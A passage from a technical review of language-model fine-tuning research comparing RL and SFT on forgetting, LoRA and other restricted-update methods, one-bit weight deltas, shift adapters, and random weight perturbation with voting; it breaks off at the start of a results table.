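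Instruction following showed the opposite pattern. On IFEval, the ES model improved from 79.7% to 81.9%, while the GRPO model dropped to 78.4%. These differences are small, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that staying close to its starting weights helps a model follow new instructions.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

RL also tends to preserve a model's other abilities better than SFT does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, trying dozens of training settings. When models trained with the two methods did equally well on the new task, the RL models had kept more of their earlier abilities.

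The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model to the tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task. Calculating it doesn't require the old training data. In the language models, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (*R*² = 0.71).

Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with other measures in a much smaller network, which they could train many times. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. It then learned to tell whether a digit was even or odd, so any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothes.

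| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, start to tuned | 96% |
| KL divergence, tuned to start | 93% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Weight change, three measures | 34–58% |

The digit task also shows why RL tends to change a model's outputs less. Suppose the starting network, shown a picture of a 4, gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 19%, "0" 1%, and the odd digits 20% in total. RL reinforces the correct answers the network already gives. Removing the odd digits and scaling up the rest gives "4" 75%, "8" 23.75% and "0" 1.25%. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the original is log(1/0.8) = 0.22. SFT could instead train on labels that call every even digit "0". A network that learned these labels perfectly would also be right every time, but its KL divergence would be log(1/0.01) = 4.6.

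Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards ends at whichever correct solution is closest to the starting model in KL divergence. The proof uses the divergence from the tuned model to the starting model, but the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence from the starting model to the tuned model.

RL's advantage depends on the responses it trains on, and SFT can gain the same advantage. When SFT used the correct labels that required the smallest KL change, the small network forgot even less than with RL. In the chemistry experiment, a simpler method that trained the model only on its own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO.

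In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for RL in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across all their models, methods and tasks was 0.52. Squaring it gives 27%, which is only roughly comparable to Shenfeld and colleagues' 71% because their figure comes from fitting a curve rather than a straight line.

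Chen and colleagues' detailed results for their two smallest models help explain the difference. The researchers compared GRPO with SFT on the model's own correct answers and with SFT on a larger model's correct answers. Each cell shows the KL divergence, followed by the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model | New task | SFT, own answers | SFT, larger model's answers | GRPO |
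|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

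In every row, GRPO had the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting. KL divergence therefore separates RL from SFT well here, but it is not a general measure of forgetting. Of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL divergence had more forgetting in only two of the six rows. Comparisons across tasks are even less reliable. Llama trained on Countdown with GRPO had a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while Qwen trained on MMLU with its own answers had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points.

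SFT's one advantage was a larger gain on IFEval, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 25.2 points after SFT on the larger model's answers and by 18.4 after GRPO. However, it lost 27.8 points on other tasks with SFT and 3.4 with GRPO. Narrow SFT could also damage ordinary conversation. The same model's AlpacaEval score fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO on the same task.

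SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers written only once, by the starting model, did not have this effect, so the answers apparently need to be rewritten as the model changes.

Because KL divergence is an average over tokens, it can hide how uneven the change is. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared next-token probabilities in Qwen2.5-32B before and after two kinds of RL. The probabilities hardly changed at more than 83% of token positions after one kind and more than 98% after the other. SFT changed them at many more positions.

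The few large changes strongly affected accuracy. When the base model wrote solutions to mathematics problems with a small share of the tokens taken from the RL model, it recovered the RL model's gains in accuracy. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the RL model's solutions removed those gains. RL had therefore kept most of the model's token-by-token behaviour and changed a few decisions that determined how the solution went.

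### Methods that hold a model near its start

If staying close to the starting weights is useful, a developer could enforce it during training. The simplest way is to penalise the squared distance from those weights, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did. This penalty doesn't distinguish between movement that changes the output, such as update B in the first section's four-weight model, and movement that doesn't, such as update A.

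Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalizes changes to each weight, with larger penalties for weights that affect the model's outputs more. Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as an approximation to limiting KL divergence. In their small network, a distance weighted in a similar way explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the plain sum of the weight changes. Both explained much less than KL divergence itself.

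Another option, common in RL training, is to penalise KL divergence directly, but this penalty does not seem to be the main reason RL forgets less. When Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

Adding the penalty to SFT has had mixed results. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) added it to ordinary SFT and to dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). DFT multiplies the loss on each response token by the probability the model currently gives that token, so the model learns little from tokens it gives a low probability. The paper calls DFT with the penalty "anchored SFT". The table shows average accuracy on three medical tests for LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 31.4% before fine-tuning.

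| Method | 10,000 examples | 30,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.4% | 36.0% | 35.7% |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0% | 31.3% | 31.9% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 33.1% | 38.1% |
| Anchored SFT | 42.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% |

The penalty for moving away from the starting model removed nearly all the benefit of ordinary SFT, though on mathematics it made little difference to SFT with 10,000 or 100,000 examples. With DFT, which had drifted far from the starting model, the penalty raised accuracy on the medical tests at every dataset size.

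*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the starting model to decide which tokens to learn from. The simpler of its two versions weights each token's loss by the token's probability, as DFT does, but takes that probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. If the frozen copy gives a token in the example response a probability of 90%, the token's loss is multiplied by 0.9, while a token with a probability of 2% has its loss multiplied by 0.02. In DFT, these weights change during training, and tokens that already have a high probability gain even more influence.

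Using the frozen copy made a large difference. Before training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 64.1% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training, it solved 68.6% with PriFT, 53.9% with DFT and 55.5% with SFT, so DFT and SFT both narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, accuracy was 35.8% with PriFT and 33.4% with SFT, though both methods led to about the same KL divergence from the starting model. DFT led to a far higher divergence. In this experiment, PriFT benefited from using the starting model's probabilities to choose what to learn. Results were clearly worse when the probabilities came from a frozen copy that had already trained on 2,000 examples.

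## Experiments that restrict what fine-tuning may change

Some experiments penalize large changes to a model's weights. Stricter ones prevent most changes, for example by training only a few hundred numbers in a model with hundreds of millions of weights. If the restricted model does nearly as well as a fully fine-tuned one, the base model probably already had most of what the new task needs.

Fine-tuning that trains only a few numbers can still move the weights far from their starting point. In the two-parameter model from the theory section, pre-training left the weights at (4, 1), the true weights are (5, 1), and the only training example is the input (1, 1) with the target 6. Suppose training may adjust only one number, *v*, and the weights are (4, 1) + *v* × (1, −0.9). Each unit of *v* raises the prediction on the training example by only 0.1, so *v* has to reach 10. The weights end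 at (14, −8), which is 13.5 from the start, compared with 0.71 for unrestricted gradient descent. On the new input (1, 0), the model predicts 14, but the correct answer is 5.

If *v* instead moves the weights along (1, 0), a step of 1 reaches the true weights. Both versions train one number, but only this one generalises. In a linear model, unrestricted gradient descent already ends at the solution nearest the starting weights, so no restriction can lead to a closer one that fits the data.

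### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, ran an early test of this kind on language models. They wrote the fine-tuned weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P v$$

where θ₀ is the pre-trained weights and *v* is a list of *d* trainable numbers that start at zero. *P* is a fixed random projection, which spreads those few numbers over all the weights. Training can therefore reach only a random *d*-dimensional slice of the full space, and the slice passes through the pre-trained weights.

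The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest *d* at which the restricted model reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% accuracy, the restricted model has to get 76.5%. The table shows estimates for two tasks. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and there are about 3,700 training examples. In QQP, it does the same for two questions, and there are about 363,000.

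| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 90% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. On a two-way task where guessing scores 50% and full fine-tuning scores 90%, the restricted model needs to score 81%, which is only about 78% of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

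A random slice can contain a good solution only if good solutions are plentiful. In three dimensions, a random line through the starting point will almost certainly cross a given plane but miss a given line. Similarly, a few hundred random directions are enough only if good solutions extend in nearly all the other directions. This supports the first step of the standard argument, that many parameter settings fit a small dataset about equally well. It does not show how far away those settings are, because nothing limits the size of *v*.

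Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell throughout pre-training, although the model never saw the tasks' training data. The tasks and the method stayed the same, so the change came from the starting parameters. Larger released models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension, though their pre-training also differed.

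### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

These results led Hu and colleagues to propose LoRA in 2021. LoRA freezes each weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α is a fixed scaling factor. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pre-trained model.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, *B* is 4,096 × 8 and *A* is 8 × 4,096, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the total. Adding the product *BA* still changes nearly every entry of the matrix, and the rank doesn't limit how large the changes can be.

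*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The supervised runs used the Tülu 3 instruction data and a set of worked reasoning examples, with ranks from 1 to 512 and the best learning rate for each setting. High-rank LoRA reduced the loss about as fast as full fine-tuning did. Low-rank LoRA kept pace at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. A restricted update therefore has enough capacity for an instruction dataset of ordinary size, but not for a large enough one.

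LoRA's performance also fell more than that of full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank did not help. LoRA also did worse when it changed only the attention matrices and left out the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a block's parameters. The number of trainable parameters does not explain this, because attention-only LoRA with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than feed-forward LoRA with 0.24 billion. Thinking Machines suggests that the layers with the most weights contribute most to the kernel that Malladi and colleagues studied, so they largely determine how training on one example affects another.

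In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, which for Llama-3.1-8B means about 3 million trainable numbers.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well on a new task while changing the weights differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared models that the two methods had trained to similar accuracy. They broke each weight matrix down into its input and output directions and looked at the ten strongest. After full fine-tuning, these almost always resembled directions in the original matrix, but after LoRA some resembled none of the original directions. The paper calls these new directions "intruder dimensions".

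Intruder dimensions cause forgetting. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pre-trained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but at high learning rates RoBERTa-base forgot more with LoRA. RoBERTa-base models trained with LoRA on six tasks in a row also forgot the earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned ones, and those with the lowest ranks, and so the fewest trainable parameters, forgot the most. Each new task added its own intruder dimensions. Restricting the number of trainable parameters therefore does not reliably prevent forgetting. Thinking Machines chose learning rates by performance on the new task alone,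 and the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so its comparison does not show which method forgets less.

### Training 13 numbers

Rank-1 LoRA still trains millions of numbers in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this to as few as one with a method they call TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U \Sigma \Big( \sum_{i} v_i P_i \Big) V^{\top}$$

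*U* holds the strongest output directions of the pre-trained matrix, *V* holds the matching input directions, and Σ holds their strengths. The main experiments used the two strongest pairs of output and input directions. Each *P*ᵢ is a fixed random matrix that mixes these pairs, and training sets only the coefficients *v*ᵢ. TinyLoRA's update can therefore only combine directions that pre-training made strong. Many weight matrices can share the same few coefficients.

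They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K word problems and reported a starting accuracy of 76%.

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed at least a million trainable parameters to work well. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised training has to fit all the wording of an example response, including many details irrelevant to solving the problem, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

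The 15-point gain from training 13 numbers may be inflated. In a second experiment, on harder mathematics, the paper lists the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, a figure it takes from other researchers. Training 13 numbers raised that to 91.8%. The paper does not explain why the two baselines differ, but a model's score on this test can depend heavily on the prompt and on how the test program reads the answer.

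The second experiment is more informative because its tests leave more room for improvement. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the model scored 40.3% before fine-tuning and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. Training only 13 numbers gave 50.1%, about two-thirds of the full gain, and training 196 gave 53.2%, or 87% of it. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got only 29% of its full gain from 16 numbers and needed about 500 to reach 88%, so the larger model needed fewer, as with intrinsic dimension.

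These results depend on what the model learned earlier. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved when fewer than five numbers were trained. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training. They also suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training changes only its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. They tested only mathematics, on models that had already been through instruction fine-tuning, so the experiments do not show that training 13 numbers could turn a base model into an assistant.

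### One bit per weight

Researchers can also fine-tune without restrictions and then discard most of the detail in the weight changes. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and kept only the sign of each difference. It then gave every difference in a weight matrix the same magnitude, initially the average magnitude in that matrix. For example, differences of +0.003, −0.001, +0.002 and −0.002 become +0.002, −0.002, +0.002 and −0.002. A short second stage adjusted each matrix's magnitude so that the outputs matched those of the fine-tuned model on ordinary web text.

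The table shows the result for Llama 2-7B Chat. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. The last two rows show results with a low-rank approximation of the differences instead.

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 13.6 | not tested |
| Chat model | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Base plus one-bit differences | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
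| Base plus rank-128 approximation | 43.3 | 11.8 | 5.85 |
| Base plus rank-16 approximation | 42.4 | 5.1 | 4.99 |

One-bit differences also worked for Mistral and MPT chat models and for Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Replacing each difference in a matrix with its sign times the average size of the differences is a crude approximation. If the differences follow a bell curve, the error is about 60% as large as the original change. Fine-tuning evidently does not have to set each weight precisely.

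Approximating the same change with a rank-128 matrix lost far more of what fine-tuning had added than storing one bit per entry did. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the two methods take exactly the same storage if the low-rank approximation uses 16-bit numbers. Liu and colleagues explain that full fine-tuning spreads its change over many independent patterns. LoRA can still work because it looks for a low-rank solution from the start, whereas nothing constrains full fine-tuning to end at one.

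The size of the change may still matter. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) found that even slightly altering the average size that BitDelta uses could make the model worse. But rescaling Llama's full post-training difference did little harm in most of Cao and colleagues' tests. One-bit differences may leave less room for error because they already only approximate the full difference.

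### One constant vector per layer

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports the most extensive test of how little fine-tuning needs to add to a pre-trained model. It uses 18 models from seven families, with up to 27 billion parameters, to test whether LoRA does something different for each input or roughly the same thing for all of them.

At each weight matrix, LoRA adds a vector to what the base model would have computed. If *z*(*x*) is the matrix's input when the model reads *x*, and μ is the average of *z*(*x*) over many inputs, the added vector splits into two parts:

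$$\Delta W z(x) = \underbrace{\Delta W \mu}_{\text{shared by all inputs}} + \underbrace{\Delta W \,(z(x) - \mu)}_{\text{specific to this input}}$$

Suppose LoRA adds the vector (3, 1) for one input and (3, −1) for another. The shared part is (3, 0), and the specific parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The shared part accounts for 90% of each vector's squared length (9 of 10). In the real models, it accounted for 89% on average.

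Gröger and colleagues then ran trained LoRA models with only one of the two parts. They used 17 tasks, such as answering science questions and sorting news articles by topic, and nine behaviours. Four of the behaviours were traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate. Three were transformations, such as repeating the input's last word. The other two, a letter cipher and a table assigning a word to each letter of the alphabet, each required an arbitrary rule that the model could learn only from the training data.

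| | Gain kept with the shared part only | Gain kept with the specific part only |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary rules | 74% | 26% |

On the tasks, the two percentages add up to more than 100%, so each part alone can produce much of the gain. The 85% also depends on calculating the average input μ from the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to answer. When the researchers averaged over every token in the prompt instead, the shared part kept 70% of the gain on the tasks and the specific part kept 93%. The claim that LoRA relies mainly on its shared part is therefore less certain than the 85% alone would suggest.

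A second experiment avoids this problem by training a constant directly. A "shift adapter" adds one vector after each layer, the same for every input and token, and leaves the existing weights unchanged. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter has 43,008 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for rank-8 LoRA.

| Method | Mean accuracy, 17 tasks and 18 models |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.620 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 |
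| Rank-8 LoRA | 0.745 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 |

The shift adapter matched LoRA and tended to solve the same problems. When one method correctly answered a question that the base model had got wrong, the other method also did so 82% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. Because the added vector is constant, any difference between the answers to two inputs must come from the frozen base model. The later layers combine the same vector with different internal states, so the vector can change the answer from "sports" to "business" for one article and have no effect on another.

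Full fine-tuning could probably improve on its low score. Those runs lasted only 500 steps and used bf16 numbers. If the training program didn't keep a higher-precision copy of the weights, rounding would have erased many of the small updates.

The shift adapter also shows that a model's behaviour can change while its original weights stay fixed. The model may now answer in French, even though its distance from the base model, measured on those weights, is zero. Across the nine behaviours, the models typically kept at least 90% of the gain only when the added vector was between 0.8 and 1.34 times its trained length. Gröger and colleagues use the width of this range to explain why random changes to a model's weights sometimes improve it.

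Repeating the experiment on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B showed when in pre-training such a small change starts to work. After 9 billion tokens of pre-training, a shift adapter raised accuracy on three text-classification tasks from 0.57 to 0.86, but on most of the other tasks neither it nor LoRA did better than always giving the most common answer. By the end of the main pre-training stage, at 3.9 trillion tokens, both methods worked on all 17 tasks. The shift adapter reached 0.74 on the released base model and 0.73 on the final instruct model, so OLMo's later instruction and preference training made almost no difference.

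One test compared how well LoRA and a shift adapter could make a model answer in each of 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pre-training, LoRA worked for 40 to 42 of them and the shift adapter for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter worked for 38 to 41. With more pre-training, the shift adapter's constant vector was enough to make a change that had previously needed LoRA's flexibility.

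### How far the choice of tasks limits the result

All 17 tasks ask the model to choose from a fixed set of answers. A base model can know the right answer and still score badly because it does not use the expected labels, and a constant push may be enough to correct that. The gains vary in a way that fits this explanation:

| Task | No training | Shift adapter | Rank-8 LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (topic of an article) | 0.511 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
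| AG News (topic of a news story) | 0.638 | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra problems) | 0.297 | 0.392 | 0.382 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.205 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 0.508 | 0.543 | 0.543 |

The two topic-labelling tasks account for more than a third of the gain across the 17 tasks. Neither method helped much on the medical questions, where a wrong answer is more likely to reflect missing knowledge. Two methods will look equivalent on a task if neither can add what the model lacks.

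The methods differed more when the model had to learn something new. On the two arbitrary rules, the shift adapter raised the share of correct answers by 68 percentage points and LoRA raised it by 87. Shift adapters also have limited capacity. Across tables of different sizes, they never stored more than about 216 entries. On a 500-entry table, they got only 115 entries (23%) right, while rank-1 LoRA got 95% right.

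A constant vector can thus store some new content, so success with one does not prove that the base model already had the ability. Performance on unseen inputs is better evidence. After training on eight of the 26 letters in the lookup table, a shift adapter correctly answered 28% of prompts containing those letters and almost none containing the others, so it had memorised the table. It learned something more general about traits such as answering in French. On instructions it had not seen, training on only eight examples of a trait gave 59% of the gain from training on 80.

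Gröger and colleagues also trained models to apply simple rules to made-up words. Before training, they checked whether a linear classifier could read the right answer from the base model's internal activations. The shift adapter learned only the rules that passed this check. It could not learn to count a word's vowels and give the remainder after dividing by three. On that rule it scored 0.36 and 0.37 on two models, where guessing would score 0.33, while rank-64 LoRA scored 0.52 and 0.55. LoRA had therefore begun to add an ability that the base models did not have in a readily usable form.

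Unlike all these experiments, instruction fine-tuning has to produce a single model that responds properly to many kinds of request. Gröger and colleagues trained a separate vector for each task or behaviour. A vector trained on one task raised accuracy on that task by an average of 12.4 percentage points but lowered it on the other 16 tasks by 0.4 points, the same as a random vector of equal length did.

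## Random changes to pre-trained weights

If good solutions are common near the pre-trained weights, we should be able to find some without training, by adding random noise to the weights and checking whether the model improves. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, report that this works for large language models. They call the area around the pre-trained weights a thicket because they believe it is dense with "experts", versions of the model that do better at a particular task. Later work reproduced their gains but disputed that this density of experts explains them.

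### How often random noise helps

Gan and Isola define the solution density δ(*m*) as the probability that random noise raises a model's score on a task by at least *m*:

$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\, s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m \,\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *s* is its score, and ε is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ = 0.001. If 100 out of 500 noisy copies gain at least 5 points, δ is 0.2 for a margin of 5 points.

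As with evolution strategies, tiny changes to billions of weights add up to a fairly large distance. For a model with 4 billion weights, the expected distance is about 63, more than 30 times the distance GRPO moved a model of this size in Hoy and colleagues' experiments. In a matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the relative change is about 5%, well within the range Wang measured between base and instruct models.

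Gan and Isola took several Qwen2.5 instruct models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and made 500 noisy copies of each. The share of copies that matched or beat the original rose with model size, from 0% to 64% on the GSM8K word problems and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. The result for the smallest model fits Altaf's finding that a random change ruined a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K.

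Matching the original is a lenient standard, because chance variation in the scores would put about half of the copies at or above the original even if the noise had no real effect. The 64% is therefore mainly evidence that large models tolerate noise. Density also rose with size when Gan and Isola required a gain of 5%, and chance variation explains this increase less easily.

Gan and Isola also ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, to test whether the same copies did well on different tasks. The rankings were more weakly correlated in larger models, and copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. They conclude that the copies are specialists. However, the correlations would also be weak if most of the differences between copies were due to chance, so weak correlations alone can't show that a copy is a specialist.

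### Sample, score, keep and vote

Gan and Isola turned this into a substitute for post-training, called RandOpt:

1. Make *N* copies of the model, usually 5,000, and add different random noise to each, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best *K* copies, usually 50.
4. Give each new question to all *K* copies and return their most common answer.

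The vote can be right even when most copies are wrong. If 20 of 50 copies give the right answer and the other 30 give many different wrong ones, the right answer gets the most votes.

The table shows some of their results. GRPO gave one answer per question, while the last two columns each used 50 votes.

| Model and task | Original | GRPO | RandOpt | Evolution strategies with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
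| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 79.8% | 83.2% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 10.0% | 32.6% | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Countdown | 10.8% | 10.0% | 63.6% | 62.5% |

RandOpt depends on pre-training. On Countdown, it scored close to zero at every model size when it started from random weights. It did not improve GPT-2, an old model with 0.1 billion parameters, and it helped Qwen2.5-0.5B only a little. Large gains began at about 1.5 billion parameters.

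A toy experiment suggests that the variety of the pre-training data matters too. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue one-dimensional signals by predicting the next value from the preceding ones. They then asked it to continue a straight line, made 1,000 noisy copies, and looked for copies that did this well. The result depended on the pre-training:

- With no pre-training, small noise hardly changed the network's predictions. Larger noise changed them but produced no good continuations.
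- With pre-training on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, the copies continued the signal in many different ways, and some followed the line closely.
- With pre-training on lines alone, the network already continued the line almost perfectly, so noise could not improve it.

In the second case, the noise seems to select among kinds of signal that the network had already learned.

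Something similar may explain part of the gain in language models. Gan and Isola analysed RandOpt's results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, using a strict marking program that rejects a correct answer in the wrong format. The 50-copy vote scored 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong. These figures imply that the original model scored only about 56% under strict marking, although the paper's main results list it at 79.8%. The 12.3 points include any benefit from voting, so they do not measure how much better the individual copies are at mathematics.

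### The same gains with frozen weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, ran Gan and Isola's code and obtained similar gains. On Countdown, they raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 66.6% to 90.8% by adding noise to all its weights. Adding noise to just one component of the first block, such as a single weight matrix, produced at least 85% of that gain.

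Next they froze every weight and changed only the token scores that determine the output probabilities. Each version of the model adds its own fixed list of random numbers, or biases, to these scores and chooses the token with the highest total. Suppose the original model scores "so" at 10.0 and "then" at 9.5. A version with biases of −0.3 and +0.4 for these tokens changes the scores to 9.7 and 9.9, so it writes "then", and the rest of its solution may differ.

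Each version uses the same biases at every step and for every question. A version that does well on the training examples is therefore worth selecting, because it may also do well on new questions. The rest is the same as in RandOpt.

For the closest comparison, Dufour and colleagues used the original code and settings, with 5,000 versions for each method and answers of up to 1,024 tokens. They also tested a simple majority vote among 50 answers sampled from the unchanged model, with no selection. These are the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct:

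| Task | Original | Noise in all weights | Output biases | Majority vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OlympiadBench (harder competition problems) | 27.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

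They compared the two methods on 28 combinations of model and task in these settings, and the difference was not statistically significant in 22. Output biases did significantly better in three combinations, all on reasoning tasks, and significantly worse in the other three, all on non-reasoning tasks.

The paper's most striking figures come from different settings, in which answers on MATH-500 could be up to 2,048 tokens long. The longer limit alone raised the original model's score from 51.0% to 63.3%. With 1,000 versions for each method, output biases reached 81.3% and weight noise 74.7%. Increasing weight noise to 5,000 versions raised its score to 80.7%, which almost closed the gap. The simple majority vote scored 77.7%.

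Voting alone therefore accounts for most of the gain in this model. Selection matters more in weaker models. On Countdown in the original settings, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 24.9% with a simple vote, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with output biases.

The two papers disagree partly because their voting baselines differ. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Gan and Isola found that a simple vote raised accuracy only from 64.8% to 66.8%, whereas Dufour and colleagues measured a rise from 66.6% to 92.0%. RandOpt's 85.0% looks like evidence of something special about the nearby weights when compared with the first result, but it is lower than the second, so there is no gain over voting that nearby experts would need to explain.

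Dufour and colleagues use the straight-line approximation from the theory section to explain why weight noise and output biases act alike. Noise inside the network becomes noise in the output scores. They tested the approximation on Countdown at places where weight noise changed the model's top-scoring token. It predicted the new token correctly in 89.7% of these cases at σ = 0.001, 75.9% at 0.002 and 47.2% at 0.004, so it is fairly accurate for the smaller noise levels that RandOpt uses.

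Dufour and colleagues conclude that nearby experts are not needed to explain the gains. They acknowledge that such experts may still exist, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. They tested only instruct models with up to 7 billion parameters. Gan and Isola had included one base model, OLMo-3-7B, whose MATH-500 score rose from 31.3% to 59.3% with RandOpt but only to 36.2% with a simple vote. A stronger voting baseline might narrow that gap, but Dufour and colleagues did not test the base model.

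### Testing single models without a vote

A real expert should, on its own, do better than the original model. In Dufour and colleagues' Countdown experiment with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the best single copy gained 11 points on the 200 questions used to select it but only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck could explain most of the difference. If a model is right about two-thirds of the time, its score on 200 questions has a standard error of up to 3.3 points, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good copies could score about 11 points too high. On new questions, copies that had scored near the top averaged 69.7%, random copies 69.4%, and the original model scored 67.7%.

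Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, combined noisy copies into one model. They made 500 copies and averaged the changes in the best ones, giving more weight to high-scoring copies and to changes that pointed in similar directions. They kept the result only if it also helped on separate examples, then repeated the process from the new weights. The table shows average scores over five instruct models and five tasks.

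| Method | Answers per question | Average score |
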